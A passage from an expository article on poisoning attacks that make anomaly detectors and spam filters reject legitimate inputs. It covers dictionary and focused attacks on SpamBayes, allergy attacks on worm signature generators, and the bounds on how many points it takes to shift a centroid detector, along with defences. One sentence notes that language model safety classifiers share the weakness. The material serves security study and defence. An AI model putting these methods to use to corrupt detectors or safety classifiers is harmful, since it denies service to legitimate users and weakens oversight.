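# How Poisoned Training Data Makes Anomaly Detectors Reject Benign Inputs

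## How an anomaly detector learns, and what an attacker can change

An anomaly detector learns from examples what normal data looks like and rejects whatever departs too far from it. Banks use these detectors to find fraudulent payments, network operators to find intrusions, and engineers to find failing machines. They are useful in security because nobody has to describe an attack in advance, since a new kind of attack should stand out from ordinary traffic. But someone who can add points to the training data can change what the detector treats as normal, and it may then start to reject benign inputs, meaning legitimate ones that it should accept. Researchers call this tampering poisoning. The people who run the system may mistake its effect for an everyday change in the data, although the two problems need opposite remedies.

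### A centre and a radius

The simplest anomaly detector measures distance from an average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe how it works. Each input is a list of numbers, for instance the length of a web request and how often each character occurs in it. From n training points x₁, …, xₙ the detector computes the mean,

c = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n,

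and takes it as the centre of normal. The anomaly score of a new input x is its distance from that centre, ‖x − c‖. If the score exceeds a threshold r, the detector rejects x. The accepted region is therefore a ball of radius r around c.

A detector only has to determine whether an input falls in a sparsely populated area, so it doesn't have to estimate how common every possible input is, which would take a great deal of data. A kernel, a function that implicitly maps the data into a space with more dimensions, lets the ball's boundary take very complicated shapes in the original data. Engineers have applied centroid detectors to network intrusions, wireless sensors and the vibration of jet engines.

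With a smaller radius r, the detector catches more attacks but also rejects more benign inputs. The false positive rate α is the share of benign inputs that it rejects, which here is the probability that a benign x lies farther than r from c.

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms, because benign events vastly outnumber attacks. On a network with one million benign events a day, a rate of 0.1% gives 1,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% gives 10,000. If analysts spend five minutes on each, that increase raises their daily work on false alarms from about 83 hours to about 830. If the same day brings 100 real attacks and the detector catches them all, the share of alarms that are real falls from one in 11 to one in 101.

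Anomaly detectors in cybersecurity need very low rates of both false alarms and missed attacks, which the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists among the field's particular difficulties. False alarms waste time. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that users who notice a system is failing may also lose confidence in it and abandon it. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who try to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off.

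### Retraining as the way in

A detector that never retrains becomes less accurate as normal behavior changes. Network traffic depends strongly on the time of day, and the sequence of system calls depends on which applications are running. Users also change their habits, which *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats as a reason to update intrusion detectors continually. Sensor signals in industrial plants drift as the plant runs, so, according to NIST, operators often retrain the detectors that guard control systems on data collected during operation.

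In the extreme case the detector updates after every input. It keeps a training window of n recent points, and when a new point x arrives it discards an old one, x_old, for example the oldest. The centre then moves to

c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n.

Nobody verifies the points that enter the window, so an outsider can influence the model. Kloft and Laskov describe the attacker's access in terms of file permissions. The attacker has "append" permission, because anyone who can send the server a request can add a point, but not "write" permission, so they cannot alter or delete existing training data.

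The attacker moves the ball in small steps, each time sending a point just inside its edge, on the side towards which they want it to move. The detector accepts the point as normal and learns from it, which shifts the centre slightly towards the point. The ball moves with its centre, so the next attack point can lie a little farther out. If the discarded point was at the old centre, one attack point at the edge moves the centre by r/n, or a thousandth of the radius for a window of 1,000 points. The centroid theorems of 2006 to 2012 give the number of such points an attacker needs.

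Analyses of poisoning usually assume a well-informed attacker. Kloft and Laskov invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a security mechanism must not rely on its workings staying secret. The assumption is fairly realistic for an anomaly detector, because someone who can listen to the protected application's traffic sees roughly the same benign data as the detector and can compute roughly the same centre. The attacker is limited more by how much of the training data they control. An attacker with arbitrary control over all of it would leave the detector almost nothing useful to learn, so Barreno and colleagues concentrate on attackers who control only part. That part is called the poisoning fraction, ν. Barreno and colleagues also note that careful hand-labelling can stop an attacker from choosing the labels of training examples. A detector that learns from unlabelled traffic lacks that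 protection.

### Poisoning and evasion, availability and integrity

Poisoning changes the model, whereas evasion changes a harmful input so that it passes a trained detector. NIST therefore assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to the deployment stage.

Barreno and colleagues make a similar cut in a taxonomy whose first version dates from 2006. They call an attack causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it does not. A second axis records the harm. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, while an availability attack gets legitimate inputs rejected or makes the system unusable. Their third axis runs from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate ones, which concern a broad class. They illustrate the first two axes with attacks on a spam filter:

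| | Integrity: harmful mail gets in | Availability: legitimate mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless messages built from the words of a planned advertisement, so that the retrained filter lets the advertisement pass | Send spam that also contains ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks normal mail |
| **Exploratory** | Replace common spam words with rarer synonyms | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

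Causative availability attacks manipulate a detector's training data to make it reject benign inputs. The motive can be commercial. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

An attacker can also cause false alarms without touching the training data, by sending junk inputs. The detector then flags the attacker's own inputs, and the alarms stop when the junk stops. But a poisoned detector rejects other people's legitimate inputs, and it can keep doing so for as long as the attack points remain in the training window.

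Integrity and availability attacks are less distinct than the table makes them look. Kloft and Laskov classify their attack as causative integrity because it aims to move the ball until it covers one harmful input. But moving the ball to one side can uncover benign points on the other, so the false positive rate may rise even if the attacker does not want it to. NIST classifies the poisoning of centroid-based detectors as an availability attack. It gives the same classification to an attack on industrial detectors that leaves real attacks undetected, which is an integrity attack by Barreno and colleagues' definition. An attack's label is therefore a poor guide to whether it will make the detector reject benign inputs.

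### Concept drift

Data also changes without an attacker. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) define concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution p(X, y) of the inputs X and the correct answers y. In real drift, p(y|X) changes, so the same input now requires a different answer. In virtual drift, the distribution of the inputs, p(X), changes, but the correct answer for each input stays the same.

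Their example is a person who reads property news while looking for a flat. Real drift occurs when the reader has bought a home and starts planning a holiday, so articles about holiday homes become relevant and articles about homes to live in no longer are. If the news site instead gets a new editor with a different style, the writing changes but the same articles remain relevant.

Researchers disagree about whether virtual drift is harmful. Zhang and colleagues set it aside, saying it does not affect a model's performance. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, warn that it can trigger false alarms and wasteful adaptation. Their warning fits anomaly detectors better. A classifier that has learned the correct boundary between two classes can keep working when inputs shift on either side of it. A centroid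 detector has learned only where the data used to lie, so it rejects benign inputs that shift outside the ball. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, hold that virtual drift is the only kind that matters in unsupervised settings, where the data has no labels.

Drift produces rejections when inputs enter a region that earlier data did not cover, which *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls "expansionary" drift. The paper distinguishes this from "zoom-in" drift, in which inputs concentrate in part of the region already seen. A centroid detector with a fixed centre would keep accepting inputs that concentrate inside its ball.

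Drift also varies in speed. Sudden drift occurs when, for example, a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when the old sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while, as when a reader takes up a new interest but keeps returning to the previous one. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) expresses the difference as a width, the distance in the stream between where the change begins and where it is complete, so sudden drift has a width of zero. Old patterns can also come back, for example with the seasons. A single odd reading is an outlier and does not count as drift.

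### Data that moves and models that move

In ordinary drift the benign data moves away from the model. In poisoning the model moves away from benign data that may not have changed. The operator sees more rejections either way, and for a centroid detector the equivalence is exact, because the score depends only on the difference between the input and the centre:

‖(x + d) − c‖ = ‖x − (c − d)‖.

Shifting every benign input by d gives the same scores as shifting the centre by d in the opposite direction.

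For example, a detector that looks only at the length of web requests, with its centre at 500 characters and a radius of 200, accepts anything from 300 to 700. Benign requests are spread evenly between 350 and 650, so all of them pass. If a software update makes every request 150 characters longer, the requests run from 500 to 800, and the detector rejects the third of them that exceed 700. If there is no update, but an attacker feeds short requests into the training window until the centre falls to 350, the detector accepts lengths from 150 to 550 and rejects the third of benign requests that exceed 550. In both cases, the false positive rate rises from zero to one third.

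Retraining on recent data fixes the first case because the centre follows the benign requests up to 650, and they all pass again. In the second case, the recent data contains the attack points, and retraining on it moved the centre in the first place. An operator who mistakes poisoning for drift and retrains on the latest traffic may therefore make the problem worse. Drift and poisoning can also happen together. Korycki and Krawczyk describe attackers who inject points during a real change to slow or cancel the model's adaptation to it.

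Some authors also call poisoning concept drift, and the usual definitions allow it. If benign inputs follow a distribution P and the attacker supplies a share ν of the stream from another distribution Q, the whole stream follows (1 − ν)P + νQ. Hinder and colleagues count any change in the distribution that generates the data as drift, so this mixture qualifies even though its benign part is unchanged. It resembles gradual drift, except that the share of the new pattern stops at ν instead of growing until it replaces the old one. Korycki and Krawczyk call poisoning "adversarial concept drift" and contrast it with valid drift, which comes from the process that the data describes. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses nearly the same phrase for evasion, in which malicious samples change after deployment to get past a classifier. Poisoning, valid drift and evasion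 can all trigger drift detectors, the statistical tests that signal a change in a stream or in a model's errors, and an operator cannot tell the cause from the signal alone.

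## The first attacks that made filters reject good input, 2004 to 2008

A centroid detector learns from data it has accepted as normal, so an attacker who wants to move the centroid has to send points that look normal. Spam filters and worm detectors of the 2000s learned from examples labelled bad, so an attacker could instead send bad input that also contained features of good input. The filter would then associate those features with the bad class and block good input that shared them.

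### Getting spam in and keeping mail out

Many spam filters of the time were Bayesian. They counted how often each word appeared in a user's spam and legitimate mail (ham), then combined the word probabilities to classify each new message. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. According to Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, opinions on whether this worked matched commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said it did, while Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, said it did not. Graham had argued in 2002 that the most innocent words in a person's mail are friends' names and terms from the person's work, which a spammer can't know.

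John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the Bayesian filter POPFile, presented two attacks on it at a 2004 conference at MIT. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. In the second, he also put a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when a message has arrived. He used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through. Users could block the second attack by turning off remote images.

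Both attacks were meant to get spam delivered, so neither was an availability attack. Graham-Cumming calls attacks that get spam delivered type I, and those that cause false positives by making innocent words look spammy type II. But a type I attack can also cause false positives. Postini warned that when padded spam gets through and the user corrects the filter, the filter learns to treat the good words in it as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming recommended regular retraining as a defence, and it does help against padded spam, but type II attacks also work through retraining.

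Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested a type II attack. They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and added to each spam message 102 words drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. The filter trained on the padded spam caught all the spam in the test, but it also rejected much more legitimate mail. The share of messages classified as spam that really were spam fell from 85% to 67%. Given the size of the collection, this means the false positive rate rose from about 3.6% to about 9.8%. The rate rose from about 1.2% to 3.7% in a version of the filter that first discarded uninformative words.

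Stern and colleagues poisoned every spam message, about 17% of the collection, and doubted that spammers could do this in practice. The most active senders would all have to cooperate, and each would have a reason to cheat, because a sender who left out the common words would get more spam delivered than the others. Filters already trained on a lot of clean mail would also change slowly.

### How an innocent word becomes a sign of spam

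Four years later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that one sender could do it with far fewer messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score,

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)),

where s(w) is the share of the spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and h(w) is the share of the ham messages that do. The score is 0.5 if the word is equally common in spam and ham, and it approaches 1 as the word becomes typical of spam.

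Suppose that the training data holds 5,000 messages of each kind. The word "seminar" appears in 20 ham messages and one spam message, so its score is 1/21, or about 0.05. An attacker now sends 101 messages that contain the word, and the filter learns them as spam. The word is in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score becomes

(102/5,101) / (102/5,101 + 20/5,000) ≈ 0.83.

No legitimate message has changed, but a word that used to count strongly in a message's favour now counts against it.

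Common words are harder to make look like spam. If "meeting" appears in 500 ham messages and 25 spam messages, its score also starts at about 0.05, but the same 101 attack messages raise it only to 0.20. The attacker needs 20 messages to raise the score of "seminar" above 0.5, and 528 for "meeting". A small number of attack messages can still do a lot of damage because each one can contain thousands of uncommon words.

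SpamBayes then smooths each score towards a prior value, which mainly affects words it has rarely seen. To classify a new message, it takes the scores of up to 150 words, those farthest from 0.5, and combines them into a message score between 0 and 1. By default it labels a message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Raising a word's score never lowers the message score, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include every possible word in the attack emails.

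This largely answers Graham's objection, since the attacker doesn't have to know which words are innocent for a particular person. Names and private jargon missing from the attacker's list do keep their low scores. Stern and colleagues had proposed a defence along these lines, in which the filter gives less weight to words that a stranger could easily guess the user uses, by moving their scores towards 0.5.

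Spam that omits the usual spam words has the opposite effect. It adds to the total number of spam messages, so the words it omits become rarer in spam and their scores fall slightly. Graham-Cumming exploited this in 2006 by flooding a filter with spam messages whose bodies were each one random eight-letter word. More real spam got through, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. But he needed 341,700 junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered.

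### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, for instance weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write the body of a message but has little control over its headers, and the filter always learns the attack messages as spam. Careful hand-labelling does not prevent the attack, because the attack messages really are spam.

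Their dictionary attack puts a whole vocabulary into each attack message. One version used the 98,568 words of the Aspell spell-checker's English dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. A third simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on emails from the energy company Enron, and tried poisoning fractions from 0.1% to 10%.

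At 1%, or 101 attack messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. It did more damage than the Aspell version because it included slang and common misspellings. The ideal attack quickly made the filter reject all legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that at 1% most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on, whichever version the attacker used. The filter labeled some of the misclassified mail only "unsure", but they considered this nearly as bad as a false positive because the user must search another folder or sort the messages by hand.

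The group repeated the test in 2010 with smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again at a poisoning fraction of 1%, which is about ten attack messages. The filter then labelled legitimate mail as follows:

| Attack | Ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet dictionary | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

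The Usenet attack cost the user 53% of legitimate mail here, against 36% in 2008, so the exact loss depends on the set-up.

An attack fraction of 1% understates the attack's size, because messages that contain a whole dictionary are very long. At 204 attack messages, or 2% of the inbox, the Usenet attack added 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail contained, so the attacker supplied about 86% of the words. In the mailing-list message *interesting paper*, Justin Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message. Mason, who had co-written the 2004 report, added that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since.

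The focused attack needs far fewer words because it aims to block one message. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. The filter learns these as spam words and discards the bid when it arrives. The customer may never notice the missing message, whereas an indiscriminate attack soon becomes obvious to users.

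To test the focused attack, the group picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and assumed the attacker could guess only some of the words in each. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000 and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance, it misclassified 32%. The effect was much stronger in the 2010 tests, where an attacker who guessed half the words got 94% of targets misclassified at a poisoning fraction of 1%, though mostly as "unsure". The results differ too much to establish how many messages a focused attack needs, but within each set of tests, the attack worked better when the attacker could guess more of the target's words.

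### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a new message, RONI trains two small filters, one with the message and one without it, and compares their errors on other mail whose labels are known. If adding the message causes many more errors, RONI leaves it out of the training data. In the 2008 version, each small filter learned from 20 messages and classified 50 others, and RONI averaged the result over five random draws.

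Every type of dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam messages reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary ones.

RONI did not catch focused attacks, because a message designed to block one future email does little harm to the filter's results on the mail RONI uses for testing. In 2010, even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages. In the larger tests, RONI also now threw out about 3% of ordinary messages. The filter caught more spam, but the share of legitimate mail it classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%, and training took about a hundred times as long. The group also warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new type of spam because they differ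 from the spam it has seen. RONI judges new messages against older ones, so it depends on the attacker not having already poisoned the older ones.

The group also tried moving the thresholds instead of cleaning the data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so the filter might still separate them if it set its thresholds from recent scores. With this change, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and labelled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, so the user had to do most of the sorting.

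### Allergy attacks on worm detectors

Attackers could exploit the bad label in network security too. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and intrusion detection systems recognise it by its signature, a pattern of bytes in its traffic. People used to write signatures by hand while the worm kept spreading. Kim and Karp's *Autograph* (2004) described a system that generates signatures automatically.

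Autograph looks for patterns in traffic from machines that have behaved suspiciously. An attacker can behave suspiciously on purpose and then send traffic that resembles ordinary requests. Autograph turns what these requests have in common into a signature, and the network's defences block everyone whose requests match it. Chung and Mok named this the allergy attack in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006), because the defence reacts to something harmless. The attack doesn't need a flood of messages, because a generator that looks only at suspicious traffic has no count of normal traffic to weigh against it. In a spam filter, an attack word has to outweigh all the ham that contains it.

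Some researchers suggested keeping a store of known normal traffic and discarding any signature that matches it. Chung and Mok argued in 2007 that this check fails whenever normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice. They designed two attacks that get past it and tested them on the signature generators Polygraph and Hamsa. The resulting signatures would have blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

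Such a check could fail because the store contains only past traffic, and a signature must also be safe for future traffic. For example, a news site might put the month in the address of each article, and its operator might use a store of traffic recorded in March. Late that month, an attacker sends suspicious traffic containing the address pattern for April. The resulting signature matches nothing in the store, so it passes the check, and on 1 April it starts to block every new article. Updating the store more often would keep it closer to current traffic, but it would also give the attacker more chances to get traffic into the store.

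Newsome, Karp and Song described the related "correlated outlier" attack in 2006. The attacker adds features of ordinary traffic to real worm samples, so that the filter blocks ordinary traffic with those features. Nelson and colleagues point out that Newsome's team did not test the attack on a real system. Language model safety classifiers that learn from captured attacks have the same weakness.

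### The antivirus allegations of 2015

Antivirus companies share malware samples with each other, so a company that accepts another's label without checking it can end up blocking harmless files. In August 2015, the Reuters report *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) published allegations by two anonymous former employees of the Moscow company Kaspersky Lab. They said that for more than a decade the company had exploited this trust to trick rival products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into classifying harmless files as malicious. They also said that some of these products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. According to bit-tech's *Eugene Kaspersky denies sabotaging rivals' software* (2015), Kaspersky Lab allegedly tricked the products by contributing deliberately mislabelled files to a malware-sharing service.

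Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied having run any such campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, said the company had itself been a victim of this kind of attack. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted their rivals' malware reports. The allegation of sabotage rests on anonymous testimony, but both companies' accounts imply that antivirus products could be made to reject harmless files through shared labels.

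## How many attack points it takes to move the model of normal, 2006 to 2012

A centroid detector, unlike a spam filter, learns only from points it has accepted as normal, so an attacker has to move its centre in small steps. Between 2006 and 2012, researchers calculated how far each attack point moves the centre, and therefore how many points an attacker needs.

To catch viruses that spread by email, a group at Berkeley built a detector that learned what a user's normal outgoing mail looked like. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls that the designers never considered that someone might contaminate the training data. This oversight led Blaine Nelson to study the problem in a 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper with Anthony Joseph. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit these two works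 with the first analysis of a ball-shaped detector under attack. The virus detector used a more complicated model, but Nelson chose the ball because its geometry is easier to analyse.

### The best place for an attack point

The attacker first chooses a direction, written as a vector a of length 1. In these analyses it points from the centre towards a harmful input that the attacker wants the detector to accept. If the centre starts at c₀ and reaches cᵢ after i attack points, the displacement is

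Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r.

The dot product measures how far the centre has moved along a, and dividing by r expresses that distance in radii. A displacement of 0.1 means the ball has moved a tenth of its radius in the chosen direction.

Suppose the attacker sends a point x = c + b, where b is the step from the current centre to the new point. The detector learns from x only if it accepts it, so b can be at most r long. Averaging x into the training data moves the centre by a small fraction of b, and the useful part of that movement is proportional to b · a, the length of b times the cosine of its angle to a. This product is largest when b has its full length r and points exactly along a. The best attack point is therefore

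x = c + r a,

where a line from the centre in the chosen direction meets the edge of the ball. A point halfway to the edge moves the centre half as far, and so does a point on the edge that lies 60 degrees off the line.

The radius stays fixed throughout. Kloft and Laskov consider this realistic because operators usually set the radius by hand after inspecting false alarms. If the detector learned its radius from the data, the attacker could poison the radius too.

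### A detector that remembers everything

Nelson and Joseph studied a detector that never discards a training point. It starts with n benign points, and from then on the attacker supplies all the new data. The first attack point is one of n + 1 points in the average, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on:

Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

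The upper bound is the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i, which is slightly larger than the sum. Solving for i gives the number of attack points needed for a displacement D:

i ≥ n (e^D − 1).

The attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance the model of normal has to move. Each additional radius requires e (about 2.7) times as much total training data.

This formula assumes that the detector retrains after every point, which suits the attacker best. If it retrains in batches, all the attack points in a batch lie on the edge of the same ball, and the centre moves by the share of the data that the batch makes up. A single retraining can therefore never move the ball by a whole radius. Nelson found that dividing the points among T retrainings is the same problem as stacking blocks so that they lean out as far as possible over a precipice. The attacker does best to increase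 the total data by the same factor each time, and needs at least

i ≥ n [(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

points. With 10,000 initial points, moving the ball by two radii takes about 63,900 attack points if the detector retrains after each one. It takes about 83,100 if the attack is spread over ten retrainings, and 260,000 if there are only three.

Nelson considered the exponential bound a good result for the defender but acknowledged that a detector that keeps every point also becomes slow to follow real changes. If the average benign input shifts, the detector needs as many new points as it has already stored to move its centre halfway to the new average, so a detector with a million stored points needs another million.

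### A detector with a fixed training window

Detectors that must follow changing data discard old points. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, showed that this removes the exponential protection. They began with a rule they call average-out, under which the detector subtracts a notional point at the current centre whenever it adds a new one. Every attack point on the edge then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so

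D = i/n.

The following table compares the attack points needed when n is 10,000:

| Displacement D | Unlimited memory | Fixed window, average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,052 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 6,487 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 17,183 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 63,891 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 1,474,132 | 50,000 |

Shifting a detector with unlimited memory by five radii takes about 29 times as many attack points as shifting one with a fixed window, but a shift of 0.1 radii takes only 5% more. Early in an attack, the stored data set has not yet grown much, so each attack point carries nearly the same weight in both detectors. Small shifts are often enough for an attacker. In Kloft and Laskov's tests on web traffic, the farthest of 20 real exploits lay 0.179 radii outside the ball, and unlimited memory would have increased the number of points needed to reach it by only about 10%. A larger fixed window helps more against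 such small shifts. Doubling its size doubles the number of points the attacker needs, but also doubles the time the detector takes to adapt to a real change.

### Which old point to discard

The choice of which point to discard affects the speed of the attack, but none of the rules that Kloft and Laskov examined prevents it:

| Rule | Point discarded | Progress when the attacker supplies all new data |
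|---|---|---|
| Average-out | A notional point at the current centre | D = i/n |
| Random-out | A stored point chosen at random | i/n on average |
| Oldest-out | The point stored longest | Somewhat faster than i/n |
| Nearest-out | The stored point closest to the new one | Linear, and faster in more dimensions |

The average position of a randomly chosen point is the centre of the stored data, so Kloft and Laskov could prove that their result for average-out also holds in expectation for random-out.

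They also judged oldest-out to be equally insecure, because the attacker knows in advance which point will leave. It is slightly worse. The oldest points date from before the attack and lie behind the moving ball, around its original centre, so discarding them pushes the centre further forward. Until the attacker has replaced the whole window of n points, the average displacement after i attack points is (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 radii. One full window of attack points moves the ball by about 1.7 radii, compared with one radius under average-out. With a window of 10,000, a displacement of two radii takes about 11,600 attack points, compared with 20,000 under average-out.

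Nearest-out looks safer because an attack point replaces the stored point most similar to it, so the centre moves only by the difference between the two, divided by n. This also keeps the stored data varied. The attacker's best response is to divide the space into regions, one for each stored point, containing everything closer to that point than to any other stored point. In each region, the attacker finds the place inside the ball that lies farthest forward from the stored point, then uses the region that offers the biggest step. Stored points that fall too far behind the ball can become impossible to replace, because no acceptable new point is closest to them any more. They would then stay in the window permanently and hold the centre back, so the attacker has to replace them before that happens.

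Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on windows of 100 points in 2 to 100 dimensions, with 500 attack points per run. The displacement grew linearly every time. In few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as it was against unlimited memory, but in many dimensions it was faster than it was against average-out.

Dimension matters because even nearest neighbours are far apart in a high-dimensional space. By Kloft and Laskov's rough estimate, if n equal small balls fill a large ball, each has a radius of about n^(−1/d) times the large radius, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 points this is 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.56 in eight and 0.95 in 100. Replacing the nearest neighbour therefore allows only a short step in two dimensions, but a step of almost the full large radius in 100. The attacker's advantage levels off when d reaches the number of stored points, because the best attack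 points always lie in the space spanned by the stored data and the attack direction.

Kloft and Laskov then tried the attack on real web requests, recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer institute FIRST. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, which gives almost 17 million possible dimensions, but about 250 dimensions captured 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests. That was still enough dimensions for nearest-out to offer little protection. They trained detectors on 250 requests and tried to make them accept 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. To get an exploit accepted, the attacker had to overwrite 2% to 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 points.

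The attack advanced about half as fast as i/n, mainly because real requests cannot match the ideal attack points exactly. Nobody knows a fast way to find the byte string whose three-byte counts come closest to a desired set. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of normal requests, which makes the attack requests long and therefore easier to notice. But an attacker can hide the extra bytes in a part of the request that the server ignores.

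### A ceiling for attackers who control part of the data

In the calculations so far, the attacker supplies every new point. A detector in use also receives benign data, which pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov modelled this by assuming each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν (the poisoning fraction) and is otherwise benign. They used the average-out rule and assumed the average benign input stays at the original centre.

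An attack point on the edge raises the displacement by 1/n, as before. A benign point lies on average at the original centre, D radii behind the current one, so it lowers the displacement by D/n. If i now counts all new points, both attack points and benign ones, the expected displacement changes as follows:

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ + [ν − (1 − ν) Dᵢ] / n.

The forward push stays constant while the backward pull grows with the distance. They balance when ν = (1 − ν) D, and the expected displacement can never exceed

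D_max = ν / (1 − ν).

The furthest an attacker can move the centre, measured in radii, equals the number of attack points per benign point. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data sends 5 points for every 95 benign ones and can move the centre by at most 5/95, or 0.053 radii. The limit rises to 0.111 radii if the attacker supplies 10% of the data and 0.25 if they supply 20%.

Solving the equation for Dᵢ also gives the speed of approach:

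Dᵢ = ν / (1 − ν) · [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i].

For large windows, the part in square brackets is close to 1 − e^(−(1 − ν) i/n). At a poisoning fraction of 10%, the centre covers 59% of the distance to its ceiling by the time n new points have arrived, 83% after 2n and 99% after 5n. The next table applies the formula to an attacker who wants a displacement of 0.1 against a window of 10,000 points:

| Poisoning fraction ν | Ceiling | New points until D = 0.1 | Attack points among them |
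|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | Never reached | – |
| 10% | 0.111 | 25,600 | 2,560 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 6,390 | 1,280 |
| 50% | 1 | 2,110 | 1,050 |
| 100% | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An attacker who controls a fifth of the training data needs fewer than 1,300 attack points to succeed. An attacker who controls a twentieth could send a million and still fail, because benign points arrive 19 times as often and move the model back. The attacker's share of the data therefore determines whether the attack can succeed, while the number of points determines only how long it takes.

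The same balance limits the attack under the other ways of storing data. A larger window delays the attack without lowering the ceiling. Unlimited memory has the same ceiling, but the centre approaches it much more slowly. At a poisoning fraction of 10%, reaching 95% of the ceiling takes about 3.3 windows of new data with average-out and about 27 times the initial data with unlimited memory.

The ceiling applies to the average displacement, so a chance run of attack points can push the centre past it temporarily. These fluctuations shrink as the window grows. When attack points make up 10% of the data, Kloft and Laskov's formula gives a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.025 radii for a window of 1,000 points and 0.008 for one of 10,000. They also simulated an attacker who controlled 5% of the data, using a window of 100,000 points, and the average displacement over ten runs closely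 followed the predicted curve.

Two assumptions matter more in practice. The first is that the average benign input does not drift. If it drifts to a new place and stays there, the ceiling applies to the distance from the new average, so drift in the attacker's direction carries the ball farther from where it began. The second is that the detector keeps learning from every benign point, including those the moving ball has left outside. If it discards them, they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov dropped this second assumption in a later step, where they also limited the false positive rate.

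### Critical fractions on web traffic

Turning the ceiling around gives the smallest poisoning fraction that can produce a required displacement:

ν = D / (1 + D).

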